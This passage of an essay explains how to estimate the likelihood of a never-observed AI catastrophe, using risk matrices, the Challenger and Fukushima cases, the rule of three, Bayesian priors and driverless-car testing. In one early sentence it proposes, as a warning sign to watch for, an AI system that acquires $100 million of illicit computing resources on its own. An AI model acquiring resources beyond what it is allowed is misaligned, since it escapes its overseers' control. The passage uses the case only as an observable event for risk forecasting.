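The essay adds that people's priors differ because their concepts differ. A common rule gives simpler explanations a higher prior, but how simple an explanation is depends on the language available to express it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, answered with a parable about an approaching asteroid. The essay uses these two to illustrate how catastrophe might be the simple outcome in Yudkowsky's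 terms and a complicated one in Bostrom's.

Averaging over many models may not bring two people's estimates into agreement. Suppose one group of models gives a 40% chance of catastrophe and another gives 1%. Someone who puts 95% of the weight on the first group and 5% on the second gets an average of about 38%, while someone with the reverse weights gets about 3%. New evidence can increase the disagreement. If an AI system finds many unknown security flaws, one person may conclude that capabilities are growing faster than our ability to control them, and the other that the warning will finally lead to regulation.

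This is a good argument against treating one person's figure as a measurement, but its claim about the likelihood ratio is too strong. According to the essay, even a thousand safe years would not settle the matter, but that is true only if both models predicted them. Under a model with a constant 1% chance of disaster each year, a thousand safe years would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of happening, so such a record would nearly rule that model out. The argument applies best to models in which the danger begins later, for example with systems more capable than any that exist yet.

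The essay also proposes that the two sides could make progress by agreeing in advance on an observable event on the path to catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. The essay's example is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. If their models predict different rates for that event, its occurrence or continued absence is evidence about which model is better.

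Some writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. According to the essay, nobody can confirm within a finite time that a loss is permanent, because a recovery might come later. The running example avoids this problem because investigators can count deaths.

### Outcomes that nobody can list

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty, now called Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that advanced AI poses a harder problem, because nobody can complete the list.

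Carpenter and colleagues contrast AI with medicine. Regulators may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. With AI, users may find applications that no developer foresaw, and a highly capable system may find routes to harm that no human has imagined. In standard probability theory, the probability of a combined event is the sum of the probabilities of its non-overlapping parts, even when there are infinitely many. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this rule presupposes events that somebody can describe, and they conclude that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning if nobody can describe them all.

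The conclusion does not follow for every question, because an assessor can define an event by its result. "An AI disaster kills at least 1,000 people before 2036" will turn out true or false, however such a disaster might happen. These two outcomes cover every possibility, including routes to disaster that nobody has thought of, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The assessor can compare their confidence in the statement with a draw from Kaplan and Garrick's basket without listing the routes.

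The missing list matters more when the assessor builds the estimate from separate scenarios. In the 1970s, critics of an American study of nuclear reactor accidents said they worried about the accidents its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category called "other" to the list of scenarios and giving it a probability. No scenario in that category has happened yet, since the analysts would otherwise have listed it, and they can use Bayes' theorem to take account of that. For a technology with a short and changing history, however, this evidence is weak, and the probability of "other" depends mostly on the prior.

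Kaplan and Garrick also pointed out that an incomplete list of possible accidents is not an argument for one option over another. Critics who rejected nuclear reactors had to propose an alternative, and the list of its possible accidents would also be incomplete. The same applies to the choice between releasing, delaying and banning an AI model.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. They mainly warn against treating the sum of the scenarios people have thought of as the whole risk. The size of the losses is also harder to estimate than the chance of crossing a threshold such as 1,000 deaths, because losses depend on the kind of disaster.

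### Deciding without a number

An organisation that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would halve the chance of a disaster that does $20 billion of damage. If the chance without the safeguard is p, the expected saving is half of p times $20 billion, which exceeds the cost when p is above 0.5%. An organisation that compares expected savings with costs and turns the safeguard down is acting as if p were below 0.5%, even if nobody has written a figure in the risk register.

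This reasoning also makes an exact estimate less necessary, since the organisation only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 0.5%. If every reasonable estimate falls on the same side, disagreement among them doesn't affect the decision. Bostrom's paper on the timing of superhuman AI similarly finds the best choice for chances of catastrophe ranging from 1% to 99%.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. This principle can favour inaction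 even when nobody has shown that the risk is low.

Threshold calculations are less helpful for extinction than for the safeguard example. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. If the loss in the safeguard example were a million times larger, the threshold would fall from 0.5% to five in a billion, and no available evidence could show whether the probability of an unprecedented event is above or below that.

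## How never-observed events reach the lowest band

Someone has to fill in a risk register's likelihood column even when nobody trusts the available estimates. Suppose managers at an AI developer meet to rate the running example, an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people. They rate likelihood on the five-band example scale and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two numbers. Any risk that scores 8 or more goes to the company's board. Real matrices have similar rules, and a never-observed event can end up with a low rating at several points in the process.

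### Rating an event without a record

A team might not identify the disaster at all. Reeves, Eveleigh and colleagues write in *The Impact of Early Design Phase Risk Identification Biases* that teams designing complex systems commonly list risks early, but often miss the events that later cause serious trouble.

If someone does raise it, the wording of the scale may determine the rating. Suppose the company has copied its descriptions from MODEC, the operator of floating oil vessels, which defines "Rare" as "Never heard of in the industry". No publicly known event fits the definition of the running example, so the managers have to choose "Rare", even if they have strong reasons to expect a disaster soon. On a scale like this, any kind of catastrophe has to stay in the lowest band until one happens somewhere.

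This definition makes more sense in MODEC's business. Companies have produced oil offshore for decades, so an accident that has never happened there is probably uncommon. A few years of experience with capable AI systems is much weaker evidence, but an event that has never happened is labeled "Rare" in both cases. Readers of the register may also miss the difference, because "Rare" sounds like a forecast even though its definition only describes the past.

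A scale defined by rates gives the managers more freedom, but they may still choose the lowest band. If someone suggests band 2, once in 10 to 100 years, and a colleague asks for evidence, there are no past cases to cite. Nobody is likely to ask for evidence for band 1, because the lack of cases seems to be evidence enough.

The managers also have no way to enter "unknown". MODEC's matrix has five likelihood levels but no such option, and the example in *Risk matrix*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), also lacks one. A team that has no idea how likely a risk is may therefore enter 1, the same score as a team that has studied a risk closely and found it very unlikely. Nobody reading the register can tell the two apart. An organisation could instead treat missing evidence as a reason for caution, as some AI developers do when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

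The managers may also choose a low rating because a higher one would mean explaining the risk to the board. The UK Ministry of Defence's warning about specialists who know the matrix applies to them too. They could get a lower rating by splitting the disaster into cyberattacks, biological attacks and accidents, since each is less frequent than all three combined.

### Scores and cut-offs

The managers settle on band 1 and severity 5, which gives a score of 5. Very different risks can have this score, because band 1 has no lower limit and severity 5 has no upper limit. The table compares four disasters that score 5 with an ordinary workplace injury.

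| Event | Expected frequency | Score | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster that kills a million people | Once in 200 years | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5,000 |
| Disaster that kills a million people | Once in 10 million years | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.1 |
| Disaster that kills 1,000 people | Once in 200 years | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 |
| Disaster that kills 1,000 people | Once in 10 million years | 1 × 5 = 5 | 0.0001 |
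| Injury that keeps one employee off work | Once in 5 years | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 |

For a disaster that kills a million people, expected deaths differ 50,000-fold between the two frequencies. If the number of deaths also varies, the largest risk scored 5 in the table is 50 million times the smallest. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2013) describes the same problem with financial losses in the oil industry. If the top category starts at $20 million, a loss just above that gets the same rating as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico cost BP.

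The managers tell the board about the injury, which scores 9, but not about the disaster, which scores 5. This ranking is defensible if a disaster that kills 1,000 people happens only once in ten million years. If it happens once in 200 years, the managers have reported a minor matter and left out a risk with five expected deaths a year.

A manager cannot change this by pointing out how terrible the disaster would be, because its severity score is already at the maximum. No risk in band 1 can score more than 5, so a cut-off of 8 excludes them all. To reach the board, the disaster would need to be in band 2, where it would score 10.

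Real matrices produce similar results. In NZTA's example matrix, a rare catastrophe scores 5, the same as an almost certain event with negligible consequences. Dover District Council's matrix ranks a "3 day" injury that "may happen on this occasion" above multiple deaths from an event that has never happened.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a matrix can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Decisions that follow the matrix can be worse than random if the more frequent risks tend to be less severe, as is likely in a register that contains both everyday accidents and catastrophes. The paper shows that these errors are possible, but not how often they occur.

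### Learning about rare events from experience

The managers may also think the disaster unlikely because nothing like it has happened during their careers. Psychologists have studied how people treat risks they know only from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of options with different payoffs. Half read a description of the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half could click each of two buttons as often as they liked to see sample payoffs before making one choice for real money.

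One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The gamble's expected loss is slightly larger, at 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned about it by clicking. Across six such problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, each time in the direction expected if people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight.

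Much of the effect came from small samples. The median student clicked 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent clicks also mattered more than early ones. Hertwig and colleagues could predict 75% of choices from the average payoffs in the second half of a student's sample, but only 59% from those in the first half.

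Later experiments found a smaller effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. By its simplest measure, the average difference between the groups was 9.7 percentage points. The difference was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, but almost zero when both were risky.

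Researchers have disagreed about whether small samples explain the whole effect. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report that Fox and Hadar attributed it to sampling error. Wulff and colleagues found that sampling error was the largest cause. When people could sample as much as they liked, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. But some difference remained even when the payoffs people saw closely matched the true probabilities.

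Most 30-year careers will pass without an event that happens once in 100 years on average, and nearly all will pass without one that happens once in 1,000 years. Decades without a disaster can feel reassuring, but they are weak evidence about which of these rates is correct.

The experiments differ from a rating meeting in two ways. In the problems that Hertwig and colleagues used, the rare outcomes had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, far higher than the yearly chance of most catastrophes. The students also learned about the outcomes only by clicking buttons, while managers can read about disasters they have never seen.

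Reading about a rare event can have the opposite effect. The students who read descriptions chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, as people had in many earlier experiments. People also tend to overestimate how common dramatic causes of death are. In a 1978 study by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues, participants overestimated deaths from tornadoes and floods and underestimated deaths from diabetes and strokes. A manager who has just read a detailed story about an AI-designed epidemic could easily rate its likelihood too high. The psychological evidence does not show which influence will be stronger in a particular meeting.

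### The Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, a Shuttle could launch every day for 300 years with only one expected loss.

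NASA flew nine missions in 1985. At that pace, the managers' figure means one loss about every 11,000 years, which is in band 1 of the example scale. The engineers' figure means one every 11 years, which is in band 2.

Managers could consult a safety officer's review of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, which found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. NASA officials argued that the earlier flights had no crews. Because the Shuttle carried people, they wrote, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They rejected a reference class with many failures and treated the Shuttle's successful flights as evidence of safety.

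Those flights could not support a figure as low as 1 in 100,000. If the true risk was 1 in 100, there was still a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed. During some of these flights, hot gas had also eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut one radius deep, so officials described the result as "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a bridge beam under a normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing.

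NASA estimated the risk again after 30 years of flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces the estimate for the first flight, 1 in 12. A news report on collectSPACE, a space history website, gives slightly different NASA figures of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was about 7%. At nine flights a year, a risk of 1 in 10 per flight belongs in band 4.

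These estimates draw on what investigators learned from Challenger and from the loss of Columbia in 2003. Benjamin and colleagues therefore worked out what risk a detailed analysis could have found just before the Challenger launch, and got about a fifth of the later estimate. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the analysis would have put it at about 1 in 50, which is much too low but still 2,000 times the managers' figure.

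The managers in Feynman's account reasoned much as people do in the rating meeting. They had a stake in the flights going ahead, and they took the fact that disaster had not happened yet as a sign that it was very unlikely. The account does not suggest that a likelihood scale led them to their estimate.

### The tsunami at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, had predicted a maximum water level of 5.7 metres. The water reached 14 to 15 metres, and the ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level.

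The prediction relied on a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in 2002. Engineers modelled the earthquakes behind past tsunamis, then varied details such as the position and angle of the fault. They did not consider earthquakes much larger than any on record. The national hazard map had a similar weakness, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014). The map gave a maximum magnitude of 7.7 to 8.0 for earthquakes off Fukushima and neighbouring Miyagi, but the 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0. An increase of one unit means about 32 times the seismic moment, the measure of earthquake size behind the modern magnitude scale.

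In *Scenario Tsunami Source Modeling and Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Assessment Method*, Sugino, Iwabuchi and Imamura (2017) calculated how likely the 2011 tsunami's water level at a point off the Fukushima coast would have seemed the day before. When they assumed that no earthquake could be larger than the largest then on record, the yearly chance of reaching that level was below 1 in a million. When they allowed larger earthquakes, it was about 1 in 1,000. Over 40 years, the chance is below 0.004% under the first assumption and about 4% under the second.

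Both figures fall in band 1 of the example scale, so an assessor who replaced the old model with the new one would have left the rating unchanged, even though the estimated risk was about 1,000 times higher.

Sugino and colleagues designed their model after the disaster, but some of their evidence came from before it. They extrapolated from earthquakes of magnitude 5 to 7 between 1980 and February 2011 to larger ones. The result nearly matched the official long-term estimate of how often an earthquake like the one in 2011 happens.

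There had also been more specific warnings. The National Research Council describes studies from 2007 and 2008 suggesting that a magnitude 9 earthquake could happen wherever one tectonic plate slides beneath another. In 869, a tsunami had flooded about as much of the Sendai Plain, north of the plant, as the 2011 tsunami did. Whether such a tsunami counted as never observed therefore depended on how far back assessors looked.

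In 2008, TEPCO itself calculated what would happen if an earthquake like one in 1896, with a magnitude of about 8.3, struck off Fukushima. Water could reach 15.7 metres at reactors 1 to 4, according to *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011). TEPCO continued to study the question, and in 2009 it raised its defences to between 5.4 and 6.1 metres, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. A survey TEPCO published in January 2011 found no sediment from the 869 tsunami in southern Fukushima Prefecture.

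### Low ratings that nobody investigates

People know about these two cases because disasters followed. When an organisation correctly puts a risk in the lowest band and nothing happens, nobody investigates the rating. A collection of famous disasters will therefore make low ratings look less accurate than they are.

Some events from the lowest band will happen even if every rating is correct. Suppose organisations around the world rate 10,000 separate possible catastrophes in band 1, each with a true rate of once in 1,000 years. About ten will happen every year, and each one's rating may look like a mistake afterwards. Benjamin and colleagues note that, with only one accident of Fukushima's type, nobody can rule out that it was a chance occurrence of an extremely rare event. Hamlin concedes that it is easy to look back after 30 years and point to risks that are now obvious.

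Earlier warnings only partly answer this objection, because people also forget warnings about disasters that never came. The Shuttle's flight record is a better answer, since two of its 135 flights ended in disaster. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of at least two losses would have been about one in a million, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

Fukushima is a less clear case. The tsunami may have had a yearly chance of only 1 in 1,000 there, since the world has many coastal nuclear plants and an event that rare would not be very surprising at one of them. If so, band 1 was the correct rating, and the mistake was to treat everything in that band as too unlikely to prepare for.

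A fairer test would cover whole groups of systems. Benjamin and colleagues compared the early failure rates of several rockets with the part of the risk that their designers already understood. The total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas. The American Delta, which used proven technology, showed almost no difference. An early American study of nuclear reactors predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation, but reactors worldwide had three in about 15,000 years, or four times the predicted rate.

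This suggests that analysts often underestimate the risks of new technology, but usually by much less than the Shuttle's managers did. A three- to tenfold error would move a risk by about one or two bands. Benjamin and colleagues chose programmes with a history of catastrophic accidents or near misses, so even these figures may be too high for technology in general.

### What studies of real ratings have found

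Few studies have examined real ratings, and their evidence is mixed. In *Risk matrix input data biases*, Smith, Siefert and Drain (2009) used psychological research to predict how people would misplace risks on a matrix, then looked for those patterns in industry data. The main pattern for likelihood was "likelihood centering", the tendency to choose ratings near the middle of the scale. If assessors do the same with catastrophes that have never happened, they will often rate them too high. Thomas and colleagues studied the design of matrices rather than the accuracy of likelihood ratings. They examined 30 oil and gas industry papers that recommended risk matrices and gave examples. Most of the matrices were coloured inconsistently, with some red cells representing smaller risks than some yellow ones. Thomas and colleagues also found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve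 decisions.

No one appears to have published an audit of the never-observed events in a large number of registers, covering both their bands and the evidence the assessors had. On a scale with MODEC's definition of "Rare", a never-observed event goes into the lowest band by definition, and the effects of open-ended bands and cut-offs follow from arithmetic. On other scales, it is unknown how often assessors choose the lowest band simply because they have no cases to count, or how often that rating is wrong. Assessors can choose a higher band without any cases, as the UK government did for "disease X".

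## What a record with no events can show

A record with no events is still evidence, and an assessor can calculate how strongly it supports a low likelihood rating. That depends mostly on how long the record is. For the running example, an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people, the record covers only a few years, so the rating depends largely on what the assessor believed beforehand.

### The rule of three

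Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation n times without a particular complication, and each patient has the same independent chance p of suffering it. The chance of n operations without a complication is (1 − p)^n. The higher the risk, the more surprising such a run would be. Statisticians usually look for the value of p that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This value is called the 95% upper limit, and statisticians call the 3/n shortcut the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to remember the rule when someone reports a complication rate of zero. After 100 operations without a complication, the risk could still be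 3%. They give the shortcut for more than 30 cases because the approximation is less accurate with fewer.

The Space Shuttle flew 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster, so the equation gives an upper limit of about 12% for the chance of a loss per flight. NASA's managers would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support their figure of 1 in 100,000 this way.

If an event can happen at any time, at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it never happens in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on λ of about 3/T. If the record starts when OpenAI released ChatGPT, at the end of November 2022, it is about four years long by December 2026. If no disaster fitting the definition happened in that time, the upper limit is 0.75 per year, or once every 16 months, which is in band 4 of the example scale.

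| To rule out every rate above | The record without a disaster must last about |
|---|---|
| Band 4 | 3 years |
| Band 3 | 9 years |
| Band 2 | 30 years |
| Band 1 | 300 years |

Four years are enough only for the first row. An assessor would have to wait until about 2322 for this kind of support for band 1. The 95% level is a convention, and changing it can change the band. With the same four years, the 50% limit is 0.17 per year (band 3) and the 99% limit is 1.15 per year (band 5).

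The record gives only an upper limit on the disaster's rate, so it doesn't show that the disaster belongs in band 4. Much lower rates fit the record better. At a rate of once in 100 years, for example, the chance of four years without a disaster is 96%.

Upper limits also become misleading when people combine them, because, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, their pessimism compounds. Suppose an assessor divides AI disasters into five kinds, none of which has happened in four years. Each kind has an upper limit of 0.75 per year, so the five limits add up to 3.75. But if the assessor treats all five kinds as one category, the same four-year record gives an upper limit of only 0.75 per year.

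### How the starting belief determines the band

Bayesian methods give an estimate instead of a limit, but they need a prior, the set of probabilities the assessor starts from. The oldest method, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, starts by treating every yearly probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n years without a disaster, each value p gets a weight of (1 − p)^n, so high values lose most of their weight. The weighted average is 1/(n + 2). After four years, the chance of a disaster in the next year is therefore 1/6, or 17%, which corresponds to band 3.

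The same rule gives 1/2 when n is zero. An assessor who used it at ChatGPT's release would have estimated a 50% chance that AI would cause or enable the deaths of 1,000 people in a single event within a year. The 1/6 estimate depends on that figure, which few people would have accepted.

Other priors apply directly to the rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, describe an observer's prior with two numbers, a and b. Roughly, the observer reasons as if they had already seen a events in b years. After x events in a further T years, their average estimate of the rate is

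(a + x)/(b + T).

The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a general rule for choosing priors that gives consistent answers whether people work with the rate or with the average time between events. For a rate, the rule sets a to 0.5 and b to 0. After four years without a disaster, the average rate is 0.5/4, or 0.125 per year, which is once in eight years and falls in band 3.

The rate could be well above or below this average. The Jeffreys prior and the four-year record together give a 22% chance that the rate is in band 1, 41% for band 2, 27% for band 3, 10% for band 4 and less than 1% for band 5. The most likely band, band 2, is lower than the band that contains the average.

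An assessor might instead have reason to think such disasters happen about once in 100 years, and give this belief as much weight as a century of observations with one disaster. Then a = 1 and b = 100, and the estimate after four years is 1/104, or 0.0096 per year, just inside band 1.

| Prior | Estimate before the record | Estimate after four years without a disaster | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% in a year | 17% in a year | 3 |
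| Jeffreys | No finite average | 0.125 per year | 3 |
| Worth 10 years with one disaster | 0.1 per year | 0.071 per year | 2 |
| Worth 100 years with one disaster | 0.01 per year | 0.0096 per year | 1 |

All four rows use the same record, so the difference between band 1 and band 3 comes entirely from the prior. In the last row, four years of observation lowered the estimate by only 4%. A colleague who wants to challenge that rating should ask where "one disaster in 100 years" came from. The Jeffreys estimate and the estimate in the last row would be equal only after 100 years without a disaster, when both would be once in 200 years.

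A single disaster would change the estimates much more than the quiet years do. It would roughly double the estimate in the last row, to 0.019 per year (band 2), and triple the Jeffreys estimate, to 0.375 per year (band 4).

Littlewood and Strigini tried to avoid the problem by choosing a prior that contains no information, so that only the data count. They did this by making both a and b as small as possible. This works reasonably well when there are some events to count, but with none, the probabilities no longer add up to 1 and cannot give a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting advice when nothing has happened. It recommends being candid rather than conservative, which means putting all the available information into the prior and using the full range of resulting probabilities.

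A deliberately cautious estimate can distort later decisions that rely on it. A government that compared an upper limit for AI disasters with an average for floods might spend most of its budget on AI only because the AI record is shorter.

### Counting conversations instead of years

The upper limit on the yearly rate stays the same if a developer counts uses instead of years. Suppose, for illustration, that people had a trillion conversations with AI systems over the four years and none led to a disaster. The upper limit is then three in a trillion per conversation. That sounds much safer than 0.75 per year, but with 250 billion conversations a year, it also comes to 0.75 per year.

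Counting uses can even make the near future look worse. If the number of conversations doubles every year, more than half of the trillion took place in the fourth year, and the fifth year will have slightly more than a trillion. With an upper limit of three disasters per trillion conversations, the limit for the fifth year is 3.2 disasters, which falls in band 5.

Counting uses is legitimate when each use is a comparable opportunity for the event. A surgeon's operations roughly meet this condition, but most conversations with a chatbot are about things like homework or recipes and could not lead to mass deaths. The relevant trials are serious attempts to cause mass casualties with help from AI, or occasions when an AI system controls something dangerous, and nobody knows how many of either there have been. If 1,000 serious attempts have all failed, the upper limit is 0.3% per attempt, but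 if there have been only ten, it is 26%. Applying either figure to the future also means assuming that attackers will be no more skilled than past ones.

Developers can still use the method for narrower claims. If they draw 10,000 answers from a fixed model, using requests that represent its ordinary traffic, and find no harmful answer, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 3 in 10,000 requests. This limit applies only to that model and mix of requests, and only if the graders would recognise a harmful answer.

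### Catastrophes that nobody would survive to record

Some catastrophes may be missing from the record because they would have left nobody to record them. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on the record of past asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and exploding stars systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers.

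Let P be the chance that such a catastrophe happened during some past period, and Q the chance that humanity's ancestors would have survived it. People are alive today if there was no catastrophe, which has a probability of 1 − P, or if there was one and their ancestors survived, which has a probability of PQ. The chance that living people will find a catastrophe in their past is therefore PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that chance is only 9%.

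In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) agrees that nobody could discover an event in their past that wiped out all life, but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. A simple example supports that view. Suppose someone drinks from one of two identical-looking bottles, one harmless and one that kills nine people in ten. If they are alive the next day, the odds are ten to one that they chose the harmless bottle, even though they could never have observed their own death.

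Survival is evidence about past catastrophes in the same way. The chance that people exist today is 1 − P + PQ, and if they exist, the chance that they find no catastrophe in their past is (1 − P)/(1 − P + PQ). The product is 1 − P, the figure that an assessor would use without any correction. The remaining disagreement among philosophers is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence, and the bottle example suggests that they may.

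If survival does count as evidence, humanity's long history puts an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall published a limit of this kind in 2019. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three gives a rough upper limit of 3 in 200,000, or about 1 in 67,000 per year. This limit does not apply to the risk from AI, which has existed for almost none of that time.

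Observer selection makes no practical difference to the running example, because nearly everyone would survive a disaster that killed 1,000 people.

### Testing for very high reliability

Engineers faced the problem of short records long before modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They consider an observer who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the observer should put the chance of at least t more failure-free hours at T/(T + t), which is one half when t equals T. For even odds of another billion hours without a failure, the observer must first see a billion, which takes about 114,000 years. By the same formula, four years without an AI disaster give a 50% chance of another four without one.

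An observer with strong prior beliefs in a system's reliability needs a shorter test, but only because most of the final confidence comes from those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini take a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing and ask what an observer must have believed beforehand to give it even odds of running for a million more. Before the test in one of their examples, the observer already gave the system a 45.8% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the test raised this to 50%.

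A development method's past success is not enough evidence either. If a method has produced five highly reliable systems in five attempts, Laplace's rule gives a 6/7 chance that the next will be as reliable. A safety case needs near-certainty, and even the 6/7 figure assumes that the new system resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically. One alternative is to design the wider system so that no single computer has to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that allowed designers to assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so designers had to add separate safety systems.

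Readers later took the 1993 paper to set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on*, reject that reading because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but that the doubt is then whether the simulation and the method of checking results can be trusted.

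*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applies the equation behind the rule of three to driverless cars. It uses the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

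How long this takes depends on the size of the fleet. In a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, one participant calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size would expose the public to the cars before those miles had provided the evidence.

The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the RAND figure. But they had been in two fatal crashes by January, when the total was about 127 million miles. Zipper (2026) writes in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that Waymo was not directly responsible for either. The American death rate, however, counts crashes regardless of fault. With two fatal crashes, the required distance rises to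 about 580 million miles. Less serious harm is easier to measure because it is more common, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had.

### When the system changes

These calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same. Waymo often updates its software, and the engineer Phil Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replied that it tests and reviews every major update. Such checks are a reason for confidence, but they are a different kind of evidence from miles driven.

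If only the most recent year's AI systems resemble those people will use next year, resetting the record raises the upper limit for the running example from 0.75 to 3 per year. A compromise is to give each earlier year half the weight of the year after it. The four years then count as 1.9 years, and the limit is 1.6 per year. Both 1.6 and 3 are in band 5. The early years are even less informative if the hazard is rising.

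In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to the same mailing list, Strigini (2025) agrees that the assumption of no change is normally wrong but defends the RAND calculation as a best case. A record too short to support a claim even when nothing changes cannot support it when things do change.

Strigini also points out that car developers always take precautions, so engineers have some justified confidence before the first mile. In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose conservative Bayesian inference as a way to use such knowledge without becoming too optimistic. Assessors state only the few prior beliefs they can defend, then use the least favourable prior that fits them. Suppose an assessor can defend only a 90% confidence that the rate of AI disasters is in band 1. After four years without a disaster, under the least favourable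 prior, confidence in band 1 is still 90%, and confidence in band 1 or 2 is 93%. Zhao and colleagues find that the method can support useful claims, but that some reliability targets remain too high to verify in practice.

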